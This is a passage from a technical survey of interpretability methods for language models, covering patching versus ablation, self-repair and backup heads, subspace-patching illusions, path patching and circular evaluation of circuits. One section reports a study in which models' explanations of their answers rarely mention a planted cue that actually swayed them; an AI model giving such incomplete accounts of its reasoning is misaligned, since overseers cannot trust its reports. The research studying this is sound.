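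Components also interact when a researcher patches several at once, so their separate effects don't predict their joint effect. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. This is because removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has been ablated. A faithfulness score measures only the first effect, because it keeps the circuit intact.

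Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, because the correct circuit is known. One paper found no interaction larger than 0.00001 in 99 of 129 such programs. A method can therefore do well on these tests without having to handle interactions.

### Patching measures a contrast, ablation measures a level

Noising and denoising give different answers because they use different backgrounds. Ablation can give a different answer again because it inserts a different value.

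Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, sets out the difference for a simplified network whose score is a linear function of the residual stream. Suppose a component writes in a fixed direction with strength α(x) on input x, and each unit of strength adds β to the score. Patching the component from input A into input B changes the score by

β × (α(A) − α(B))

while zeroing it on input B changes the score by

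−β × α(B)

Patching thus measures how the component differs between the two inputs, while zero ablation measures its absolute level on one of them. With β = 1 and strengths of 5 on A and 4 on B, patching changes the score by +1 and zeroing changes it by −4. With strengths of 3 and 0, patching changes it by +3 and zeroing has no effect. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other. Mean ablation falls between the two methods because it measures how far the component is from its average over some set of inputs.

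These identities can produce apparent self-repair in a network where no component compensates for another. In a companion paper, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), Khemais proves the identities and constructs cases where patching any single component reverses the model's decision but ablating any single component does not. In a simple case, the decision is the sign of a score, which is the sum of a constant −1 and two components that each add 2 on input A and 0 on input B. The score is 3 on A and −1 on B.

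- Patching either component from A into B raises the score from −1 to 1, which reverses the decision.
- Zeroing either component on A lowers the score from 3 to 1, which does not.
- Zeroing either component on B changes nothing.

Each component's output is the same whether or not the other is ablated. A researcher who ran only the ablations might still conclude that each component takes over when the other fails.

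The identities are exact only if deleting one component leaves the others' outputs unchanged. Khemais tested them with 39 ablations on small transformers trained on a synthetic task. The simplified model's predictions of the edited network's behaviour got worse as the interaction grew (rank correlation −0.83).

Khemais also compared patching with ablation in a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on five IOI examples. A search found up to six heads or MLPs per example, and patching them all recovered between 67% and 100% of the gap between the two prompts. The effect of zeroing the same components differed from this recovery by 0.22 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is the whole gap. So the two operations are not interchangeable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between contrast and level, because the background changed along with the inserted value: the patches went into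 the corrupted run and the ablations into the clean run.

### Self-repair

In all of these toy examples, the surviving component's output stays the same when the other component is removed. In a trained transformer, however, self-repair can involve later components changing their outputs.

Wang and colleagues' backup name movers were an early case. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer compensated. They also found that late MLPs, which normally reduce the score of the leading token, reduced it less after the ablation. Both effects occurred even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, so a model can compensate for missing parts without having been trained with parts missing.

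Normalisation causes some of the apparent repair by rescaling activations, but Gong and colleagues still found a substantial response in the backup heads after excluding this effect. When they deleted GPT-2 small's three main name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Deleting both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

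#### Finding a backup that is not yet active

A search that deletes one head at a time can't distinguish a perfect backup from an irrelevant head. Suppose y = max(a, b), where a and b are both 1 in the clean run and deletion sets a component to 0, and suppose a third component c has no effect on y. Deleting only b or only c from the clean run doesn't change y. After a is deleted, deleting b lowers y from 1 to 0, while deleting c still changes nothing.

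Gong and colleagues' ranking avoids this problem because it compares each head's effect before and after they remove the name movers. Its detection score was 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665, and the best that used only the damaged model scored 0.767. The damaged-model method does worse than the ranking because it also favours heads that already mattered in the intact model.

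A control experiment tested whether any similar damage would have exposed the same heads. It used the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that were closest to the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by deleting them. Deleting those sets instead gave an average score of 0.40, so the growth was specific to the loss of the name movers.

Deleting a head can have a larger effect after other deletions simply because less of the network is left, as in the max example, so a larger effect alone doesn't prove that the head responds to the damage. Gong and colleagues tested for a response by deleting the name movers while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. In a network like Khemais's toy case, freezing the surviving component would have no effect, since its output doesn't change. The further drop therefore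 shows that some of the model's resilience comes from heads changing their outputs.

Freezing the eight heads that the paper's own method ranked highest worsened performance by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the results for random heads varied widely.

The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. Across 12 further tests on several kinds of heads, the ranking agreed with the freezing results in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other language models, adding the heads chosen by the method to a circuit worked better than adding random heads. In five of the eight, it also worked better than adding the model's next induction heads, which is a stronger control.

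Even in GPT-2 small, the selected heads were an imperfect substitute for the documented backups. When Gong and colleagues deleted eight random heads along with the name movers, the logit difference was 1.24 away from the result for the documented set, almost as close as with the selected heads (0.99). The random heads reproduced the full output distribution less well than the selected heads did.

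#### Backups that do not respond

The label "backup" may also cover heads that do different things. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured the NIE of each documented backup before and after removing the name movers:

| Head | Change in its effect when the name movers are gone |
|---|---|
| 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 | At most 0.02 in either direction |
| 10.2 | From +0.05 to +0.31 |
| 10.6 | Up by 0.10 |
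| 11.9 | Up by 0.07 |
| 11.2 | From −0.36 to +0.24 |

The three heads in the first row are among the four that Wang and colleagues found most similar to name movers. They contribute about the same with or without the name movers, although their negative interaction effects might suggest that they act as backups. A negative interaction shows that a head matters less when the rest of the network has clean input, but it doesn't identify which other components are responsible.

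This result is hard to compare directly with Gong and colleagues' high detection score. They measured changes in the whole output distribution, whereas *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured the logit difference and ablated heads by inserting activations from three-name prompts.

### Do backups switch on, or were they working all along?

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that become active when others fail. Ahmad and colleagues reject this account, arguing that a component that seems to compensate was already responding to the deleted one, usually by counteracting it. Deleting the upstream signal also removes this opposition, so the measured output recovers.

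The two accounts predict different responses to a partial edit. A component that switches on should stay at its resting level until the damage passes some threshold, while one that was always responding should change in proportion to the damage. Most ablation studies can't distinguish these responses because they compare the intact model with only a single damaged version.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of their swap between true and false statements. In each of four models, the one or two neurons they edited carried just over half of the judgement. They set the neuron's activation to a dose λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is halfway to its value on the matching statement with the opposite truth value (its partner), and −1 is the partner's value. At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron or attention direction r contributed to the correct answer. The results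 fitted a line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ

The slope γ_r measures the coupling to the edited neuron, and own_r is the contribution at dose 0. Suppose own_r = 1 and γ_r = −2. At the normal dose of 1, the component contributes 1 − 2 = −1, so it opposes the answer. At dose 0 it contributes +1, and at dose −1 it contributes +3. The component appears to compensate for the edit, but its contribution follows the same linear rule at all three doses.

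Ahmad and colleagues could test 81 later components, and 68 of them had slopes distinguishable from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a typical error of about 9% of the response's range. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads that their edit could affect followed a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

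#### The dose of an ordinary ablation

The dose scale also shows a problem with zero ablation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zeroing it on the true statement moves the activation from 6 to 0, past the partner's value of 2, which is a dose of −2. Zeroing it on the false statement moves the activation from 2 to 0, further from the partner's value of 6, which is a dose of +2. Zero ablation therefore weakens the neuron's signal for the true statement and strengthens it for the false one, so averaging the two results would combine opposite interventions.

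#### What the disagreement is about

Part of the dispute is over the word "repair". Both groups agree that the weights stay fixed and that later components produce different outputs after the edit. A counterweight would pass Gong and colleagues' freezing test, because holding it at its original output would keep it working against the answer. It would also meet their definition of a backup if its effect was larger after the deletion than before. They found that the backups' response grew as the team removed more name movers, which is also compatible with a linear relationship.

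The factual disagreement is about the shape of the response and the component's role in the intact model. Head 11.2 went from hurting the task to helping it, which fits the counterweight account. Head 10.2's effect was close to zero at first, which could mean that the head was dormant or that its response line happened to pass near zero at the normal dose. Measuring its effect at several intermediate doses would help distinguish these possibilities.

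Ahmad and colleagues make a good case against a sudden switch for the components they tested, but not for their broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They chose components whose output directions correspond to words for truth or falsehood, and most of the evidence comes from one task. Thirteen of the 81 components had no reliable slope, and three of the ten IOI heads did not follow the law. The line holds only for doses between 1 and −1; beyond −1 the response levels off. The held-out doses fell within that range, so they show that the response is smooth but can't rule out every other smooth curve.

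### Patching a direction that the model does not use

An intervention can also act through a pathway that is inactive when the model runs normally. The best-known argument for this concerns subspace patching, which changes an activation only along a chosen direction. Researchers use it to test whether that direction represents a particular feature.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda made the argument in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A hidden layer of three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), with an output of 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x, illustrates their point. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is a dormant pathway. Only the third passes x to the output.

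Now we patch only along the direction (1, 1, 0), with x = 2 in the original run and x = 6 in the donor run. The hidden layers are (2, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 6). Half of the difference in h₁ + h₂ is 2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (4, 2, 2). The output is then 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, the same as in the donor run. The patch looks completely successful, but it didn't change h₃, the only number that normally determines the output. The output changed because the patch used the difference in h₁ to change h₂, which is 0 in both runs.

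Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in real models on IOI and factual recall. They expected it to be common in MLPs, which have many directions that don't affect their output. In GPT-2 small, for example, an MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 numbers but writes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on what it writes. They did not reject subspace patching altogether, and presented a successful case on IOI that was guided by earlier circuit analysis. They concluded that changing the output as predicted isn't enough to show that the model uses the direction.

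Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

Another three-number network shows why the definition is hard to apply. Let h = (x, x, x) and let the output be h₁ − h₂ + h₃, which again equals x. Patching h₁ alone from 2 to 6 changes the output to 6. It seems reasonable to say that h₁ represents x and affects the output, since h₁ equals x and the output depends on it directly. But the direction (1, 0, 0) is half of (1, 1, 0) plus half of (1, −1, 0). Changes along the first of these don't affect the output because the contributions of h₁ and h₂ cancel, and activity along the second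 is always zero because h₁ and h₂ are equal. The supposed illusion has the same structure, and apart from scale, the two examples are the same network described with different axes.

Checking whether the patched state is realistic doesn't resolve this either, because neither patch produces a state that occurs naturally. The first makes h₂ nonzero, and the second makes h₁ differ from h₂. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a study of merged language models, addresses the same concern by reporting how far each edit moves the activation compared with its normal variation between prompts. It describes the results as responses to a specified intervention, without claiming that the model normally works that way.

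Both sides accept that a patch along a chosen direction can control the output. They disagree about whether the patch must also act through a pathway the model uses on ordinary inputs for the direction to count as an explanation. They also disagree about how often the failures in real models come from the method itself rather than from how researchers train and test it.

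## Designs that isolate one site and read the effect elsewhere

To find out which route an edit's effect takes to the output, a researcher can edit one activation, decide in advance which later components may respond, and measure the effect somewhere the edit did not touch. Designs of this kind have no common name, but they can be described as "site-isolated."

### The procedure

1. Name the site in full: component, layer, token position and point in the computation. This guards against slices taken after the output projection and vectors from the wrong layer.
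2. Edit only that site, and confirm that nothing else changed at that point in the run. Otherwise a stray edit could produce the effect.
3. Choose which later components may respond, and hold the others at values recorded in an earlier run. This separates the component's own contribution from self-repair. Holding the normalisation scales as well removes the effect of rescaling.
4. Let the model recompute everything else. A probe score recalculated from saved vectors would show only how the edit lines up with the probe's weights.
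5. Read the effect at a later, unedited site and at the output. The later site should preferably be at another token position, as in Sun and Kazakov's second tool-call experiment. This removes the readout confound, and the output shows whether the effect reaches behaviour.
6. Repeat with a matched edit of the same size in a comparable place, but with unrelated content. If it has the same effect, the original result may reflect general disruption.

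The procedure doesn't help when the output score is saturated or when the researcher chose the site because it had a large effect on the same prompts.

### Path patching, run by run

Path patching restricts an edit to one connection. Suppose the question is how much head A affects the output through a later head B.

1. Run the clean prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save A's output.
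3. Run the clean prompt with A's corrupted output in place, holding all other heads before B at their clean outputs. Save the input that B receives and ignore the model's answer.
4. Run the clean prompt again with A unedited. Give B the saved input, let everything after B recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

A has its clean value in the last run, so its corrupted value can affect the output only through B. To measure A's direct effect instead, the researcher holds all later heads at their clean outputs in the third run and reads the logits from that run.

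Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used path patching to trace the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium backwards from the logits. They let the model recompute the MLPs, so their path from one head to a later head includes any route through the MLPs between them. Patching only the later head's queries, or only its values, shows whether the earlier head affects where the later head attends or what it copies. In this circuit, the inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries.

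Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two arrangements of components A and B. In one, A affects the output through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and boosts or cancels part of the signal. In the following example, A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and B always equals A.

| | A acts through B | A acts directly and B adjusts |
|---|---|---|
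| Output | 2B | 3A − B |
| Corrupt A and let B respond | Falls by 2 | Falls by 2 |
| Corrupt A only on its direct path | No change | Falls by 3 |
| Corrupt only what B receives from A | Falls by 2 | Rises by 1 |

Ordinary patching of A has the same effect in both columns. Patching B would distinguish the two here, but only because B has no input besides A. In a transformer, B's input is a stream that many components have added to, so patching B's whole output mixes A's influence with theirs. The two path effects add up to the total because neither formula multiplies A by B. If one did, the total would also include a separate interaction effect.

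The number of paths a researcher must patch also depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". In a corrupted run, restoring two paths is enough, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, because the model then recomputes the head's output to the neuron correctly. But a researcher who starts from a clean run and corrupts every path outside the circuit must leave three paths clean, including the one from the head to the neuron.

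### Blocking attention to named tokens

Replacing a head's output removes everything the head contributes. A narrower edit stops the head from attending to particular tokens. The usual method sets the head's attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero. Other heads can still attend to those tokens.

Blocking a head's attention to some tokens increases its remaining attention weights, because they must still add up to one. If the head gave a third of its attention to the blocked tokens, each remaining weight rises by half. The block also makes the head copy more from the other tokens, so a control should block different tokens that receive similar attention.

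Merullo and colleagues blocked attention to test heads that seemed to carry information about a question. The prompt listed three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. When the researchers stopped the candidate heads from attending to the question's words, accuracy fell to 35%. Guessing would give 33%, so the block removed about 90% of the model's advantage over guessing. Accuracy was 49.9% when they applied the same block to three random heads from those layers.

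They also adjusted four middle-layer heads to act as they would in the indirect object circuit. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and unedited later heads changed as expected from that circuit.

#### One head and one earlier word

In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) used blocking to study how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The prompt listed all 5,651 candidate codes. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each choice is a single token. Saha Roy measured how strongly the model preferred the token it wrote over the competing tokens, and how far this preference fell when a head's output was set to its average.

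Head 30.11 matters when the model has already mentioned a similar code. For example, if the model's reasoning named N18.1 and it is now writing N18.9, the head attends back to N18.1. The head puts an average of 33% of its attention on such earlier mentions, compared with 2% for random heads. Blocking that attention removed the head's entire effect on the choice.

Head 28.21 helps choose the first letter of a code and gives 45% of its attention to the list entries that begin with that letter. Blocking those entries removed 70% of its effect. For both heads, blocking other, matched tokens removed none of the effect.

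These results show that each head's effect depends on what it reads at those tokens, but not which property of the tokens matters. When Saha Roy replaced the earlier mention of the similar code with filler or with another code, the model's preference fell, but the experiment detected no difference between the replacements. The head may not use the identity of the earlier code.

The block also accounts for only one head's contribution to the decision. Head 30.11's effect averages 0.28 nats, while the model's median preference at these tokens is 3.38 nats. Saha Roy tested only three heads this way, and the evidence for the other heads' roles comes only from attention patterns.

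Another of Saha Roy's experiments shows why an internal effect needs a check against ordinary output. Sixteen middle-layer heads seemed to determine a code's first letter during the reasoning, shortly before the model wrote it. When Saha Roy ablated them over that stretch of reasoning and forced the model to name a code immediately, the preference for the correct letter fell by 132%, which means it reversed. But when Saha Roy kept the original reasoning and measured the preference where the model normally writes the letter, the fall was only 23% as large. Later computation could largely recover the letter from the text.

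### Holding later responses fixed

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30. Changing the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29, just before the answer, changed the model's choice from 17 to 15.

Both answers begin with the token "1", and Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that token. The edited and unedited runs therefore had identical text at that point, and any difference in the second digit had to come from the keys and values the model stored for the earlier position. The readout was the log-probability of "7" minus that of "5", which was 0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it.

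They traced about 68% of this change to layers 32 and 33 by swapping stored keys and values between the two runs. They then looked for the heads that read the stored information. In the edited run, they replaced the output of head 33.26 with the output it produces when the stored values in those two layers come from the unedited run. They did the same for the other 31 heads in layer 33 as a group.

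Each replacement restored the answer 17. The two changes to the residual stream were almost equal in size, and their immediate contributions to the readout were 0.022 for head 33.26 and 0.023 for the others. Yet by the end of the model, head 33.26 had moved the readout by 0.153 and the others by only 0.034.

To test whether later MLPs caused this gap, Huang and Liu fixed the MLP outputs in layers 34 and 35 at their values from the edited run with no heads replaced. This kept the MLPs from responding to the replacement but preserved their response to the original neuron edit. Using values from the unedited run would also have undone part of that edit.

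With the MLPs held fixed, the two effects were 0.033 and 0.031, and the gap shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025. Nearly all of the gap therefore depended on how the later MLPs responded. The final normalisation was free to change, but it contributed only about 0.00003 to the original gap.

The result is clear, but only for one unusual prompt. Huang and Liu chose it because it was the only case in their measurements where an edit switched the preferred answer, and the model was already close to a tie between 17 and 15. On a second prompt, holding the MLPs fixed changed the gap from 0.045 to −0.010, which reversed the order of the two effects. Only one of 12 new wordings met the conditions for another test, and with that wording the gap fell from 0.147 to 0.010.

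There is also little evidence that head 33.26 is special. Replacing a control head's output barely moved the readout, but this changed the output only 4.4% as much as the main edit changed head 33.26's output, so we would expect a smaller effect.

### Editing the decision and reading the explanation

A model's explanation of its answer may draw on what led to the answer, or it may be a plausible reason made up afterwards. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested this with a known influence, a sentence before each multiple-choice question claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned it in their explanations.

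Eftekharizadeh edited the residual stream at the last token of the decision prompt, where the model gives its answer, and measured the effect at the end of a later question, "Why did you choose (X)? Because", just before the explanation began. Fixing the answer in every condition prevented an edit from altering the explanation by changing the decision.

The edit changed the residual stream along a direction fitted to identify the option named in the cue. It either deleted the component along that direction or replaced it with the value from a prompt whose cue named a different wrong option. The effect is scaled so that 1 would mean the edit moved the next-token probabilities as far as changing the cue itself does.

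In new examples, the fitted directions explained 94% to 97% of the variation in the edited activations caused by changing the cue. Yet the largest effect on the readout was 0.0028, from the deletion in Llama-3.2-3B. Deleting a random direction matched to the activations' overall statistics had a smaller effect, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of similar size.

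Eftekharizadeh's assumption that the scrambled direction carries no cue identity is too strong. The procedure builds this direction from the same activation differences, and the cue accounts for nearly all of their variation. Deleting the direction may therefore remove information about other options the cue could have named. The comparison is good evidence that the effect is not specific to the intended pair of options, but weaker evidence that the effect is unrelated to the cue.

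Another experiment by Eftekharizadeh shows that a patch can mislead without a matched edit for comparison. Patching component outputs from the decision run into the explanation run moved the readout by 0.194, but patching in outputs from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. The first result alone is therefore weak evidence that the explanation reuses the decision's computation.

Edits along directions of equal length can also differ in size. Deleting a unit direction v from an activation h changes h by |h·v|. If h = (3, 4), deleting (1, 0) removes 3 and deleting (0, 1) removes 4. Llama-3.2-1B was the only model where replacing the cue component had a larger effect (0.00047) than both controls. The cue edit in that model was about three times as large as one control edit and twelve times as large as the other, so the size of the edit could explain its larger effect.

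Changing the option the cue names while keeping the answer the same also switches the cue from agreeing with the answer to contradicting it. An effect could come from either change.

Explanations could still depend on the cue despite the small effects, because the sentence containing it remains in the explanation prompt, where later tokens can attend to it without using the edited activation. An edit could also change token probabilities without changing the text. In Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of 2,010 text measurements with one random seed were exactly zero, but the model always wrote its most likely token, so changes in probability too small to alter that token would not appear. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these interventions did not establish causal use.

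### An illustration: one head in the indirect object task

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a search points to a head H in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A probe on the residual stream just after that layer identifies the repeated name, and the probe's score changes when the researcher edits H. The researcher wants to know whether H affects the model's choice of "Mary" and, if so, through which path.

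The site is H's 64 numbers before the output projection, at the final token, "to". The clean prompt ends "John gave a drink to" and has a logit difference of 3.5 in favour of Mary. The replacement value comes from the same sentence with Mary as the giver. The researcher makes four measurements:

- Total effect: replace H's output in the clean run and let everything later respond. Record the logit difference and the name movers' attention to "Mary".
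- Direct effect: make the same replacement, but hold all later heads, MLPs and the final normalisation scale at their clean values.
- Effect through the name movers: use path patching to pass the edit only to their queries.
- Matched control: repeat all three measurements on another head in layer 8, scaling the change to its output to the same length.

| Result | H acts directly | H acts through the name movers | H only moves the probe |
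|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference when everything responds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fall when later components are held | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall when only the name movers' queries receive the edit | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Name movers' attention to "Mary" | Stays at 0.6 | Falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | Stays at 0.6 |
| Probe just after layer 8 | May change | May change | Changes |

The probe can't distinguish the three cases, but the other measurements can. The S-inhibition heads would fit the middle column.

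A real head might act through both routes, with a direct effect of 0.3 and an effect of 0.7 through the name movers. It could also have a direct effect of 1.0 but a total effect of zero, if later components compensated for the edit. If the matched head gave the same results as H, the experiment would provide no evidence that H has a special role.

### What isolation costs

An isolated effect is a narrower measurement than a total effect. It shows what an edit does when certain parts of the model cannot change in response, a condition that may never occur in normal use.

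A component held fixed keeps an output computed from an input it no longer receives. Huang and Liu acknowledge that they did not test whether the resulting mixtures of activations occur naturally. The choice of which components to hold can also change a component's apparent role. In their main prompt, the 31 other heads had an effect of 0.034 when both late MLPs were free to change. They calculated that holding only the layer 34 MLP would raise this effect to 0.062, while holding only the layer 35 MLP would lower it to 0.010.

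Replacing nearly everything outside a candidate set is riskier still. Saha Roy kept the 40 heads that ranked highest for choosing a code's first letter in each summary and set the outputs of the other 1,560 to their averages. The model's preference reversed, to about −0.6 times its original value. But inserting the top 40 heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary restored 78% of the original preference. The 40 heads depended on background from the other heads, which the averaging had removed.

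Measuring only direct effects leaves out components that work through others. Saha Roy's analysis estimated every head's effect from gradients, but a software fault at first cut off all routes through later attention layers. At ten choices in one summary, the estimates correlated with the heads' measured effects at only 0.36, compared with 0.84 after those routes were restored. Across the choices between similar codes, head 30.11's estimated direct contribution was 0.05, but its measured effect was 0.27.

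Editing one site at a time can also miss mechanisms spread over several. When Saha Roy inserted head outputs into another patient's run, the top three heads restored 16% of the preference for the right first letter, while the top eight restored 67%. Most of the recovery appeared only when the other five heads acted together with the top three.

Editing Huang and Liu's neuron could switch the model's answer, but the neuron carried little of the difference between two ordinary instructions. They swapped its activation between requests for a number and requests for a random number. In Qwen3-4B, this moved the output distribution for one request slightly away from the other's. Swapping the whole residual-stream vector in the same layer closed 42% of the distance between the two distributions, but that vector combines the outputs of every earlier component.

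## How selecting a circuit can make its evaluation circular

A researcher who isolates a site perfectly can still be misled if they chose the site for its high score and then use that same score as evidence. Neuroscientists encountered this problem in brain imaging. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it "circular analysis" or "double dipping".

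A brain scan records activity in thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and researchers often report results only for the region that responds to their task. To show how this can mislead, the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, simulated four conditions, A to D, with no true difference between A and B. Selecting the region by its difference between A and D, then measuring it on the same data, made A and B appear to differ significantly (p < 0.01). The selection favours voxels where noise raised the reading for A, and that noise also puts A above B. The false difference disappears when the region is selected using independent data.

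Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined a year of brain-imaging papers in five leading journals. Begley's *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* reports that 57 of the 134 papers double-dipped at least once. Reusing data is harmless only if the reported statistic is independent of the selection criterion when there is no real effect.

### The largest of 144 estimates

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads has any effect on a task, and a researcher estimates each head's effect with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.05 nats. Each estimate is zero on average, but the largest of 144 draws from a standard normal averages about 2.63, so the largest estimate averages about 0.13 nats. A head chosen in advance would reach that value less than once in 200 experiments. The five largest estimates would average about 0.11 nats, but estimates for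 the same five heads on new prompts would average zero.

The inflation grows with the number of candidates. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components when each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. With the same errors, the largest of that many estimates would average about 0.21 nats.

Real effects reduce the inflation but don't remove it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the best-measured candidate's estimate exceeds its true value on average:

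overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are heads. If the 144 heads' real effects average zero and vary as much as the errors do, σ is about 0.071 and h² is 0.5. The top head's measured effect is then about 0.19 nats, twice its real effect of about 0.09.

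In practice, the errors are not independent, because the researcher measures all the heads on the same prompts. An error that raises every head's estimate equally doesn't change their ranking, so the inflation may be smaller than in this example.

### Reusing examples, scores and interventions

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced a search method called ACDC, starts by choosing a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric. The search also needs a way to replace activations outside the circuit. An evaluation can reuse the search's prompts, metric or replacement method, and switching to new prompts removes only the first kind of reuse.

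Noise inflates the result when a circuit is evaluated on the same prompts used to find it, as with the 144 heads. Testing one finished circuit on new prompts removes this inflation, but comparing many circuits on the new prompts and reporting the best brings it back. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes the same point about language model leaderboards, where ranking by held-out results still favours lucky models.

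Testing a circuit on new examples can convincingly rule out luck in its selection. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) looks for heads that carry the influence of misleading cues, such as a suggested answer. For each of four types of cue, the researchers selected heads without using that type and then tested them on it. Recovery after patching was 0.81 to 0.98 in a Llama model and 0.60 to 0.75 in a Gemma model, while random heads averaged 0.01 to 0.06. Noise in the selection examples can't explain this gap, but the result still depends on whether recovery after patching is a good measure.

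A search that maximises a score will tend to find circuits with high scores. A high score on new prompts shows that the result generalises, but it doesn't test whether the score measures what the researcher wants to know. This problem is extreme when an edit is scored with the probe that supplied its direction. It is milder in Gong and colleagues' test of attribution, which used backup heads that Wang and colleagues had characterised by their direct effects.

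Suppose component P outputs 4s and component Q outputs 3, where s is a signal from elsewhere in the model, and the model outputs the larger of the two. On every task prompt s is 1, so the model's output is 4 and comes from P. A researcher looks for a one-component circuit by testing each component with the other set to zero and s replaced by 0.5, its average over unrelated prompts. P then gives 2 and Q gives 3, so the search selects Q, which is closer to 4. The same ablation on new task prompts still favors Q, because it always sets s to 0.5. If the researcher restored s to 1, P would give exactly 4 and the search would select P.

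"Circular" usually refers to reusing data, so calling the last two problems circular broadens the term. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, also uses it more broadly, for analyses that present existing knowledge as new discovery because they never test a hypothesis against what was already known. Rubinov estimates that this problem has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade.

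An evaluation can reuse the score and intervention that selected a circuit even when its examples are new, as in a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues. They selected circuits with ACDC, which removes a connection if replacing its value with one from a corrupted prompt keeps the output distribution close enough to the full model's. They measured closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They then tested the finished circuits on 225 unseen sequences per condition, but measured faithfulness with the same divergence and the same replacement. They also measured accuracy and ran other tests, so their conclusions don't depend on faithfulness alone.

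### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked how often selecting a circuit by its faithfulness score means passing over a better one of the same size. Their main score was the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs and the intact model's on 100 prompts. They compared it with answer agreement, which is how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, including when the model was wrong. (On one task, where the model must complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt, they counted valid years instead.) A score misranks two circuits if the one with lower agreement scores better.

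They first ran the experiment without a search, by swapping some components of published circuits for others and comparing the results. With resample ablation, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four tasks that used circuits from earlier studies. On the task with years, the error rate was 4.4% with resample ablation but 53.4% with zero ablation, slightly worse than chance. The circuits that the score wrongly ranked higher under zero ablation gave valid years 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits they were compared with.

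The same problem appeared in circuits from four search methods. With resampling, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, but most of these mistakes reduced agreement only slightly. The average loss in agreement was between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts with three replacement draws each give 300 answers, so a loss of 1 point is three answers. The score and the agreement measure also used different prompts, so chance alone would misrank some pairs of nearly equal circuits. The large losses under zero ablation are better evidence of a fault in the score.

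Changing the formula didn't remove the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits that searches had found on these tasks, logit difference, probability difference and KL divergence all three ranked the worse circuit higher. In 144 of these, or 0.9% of all comparisons, choosing the worse circuit lost at least 5 points.

#### Restoring the model's own signals

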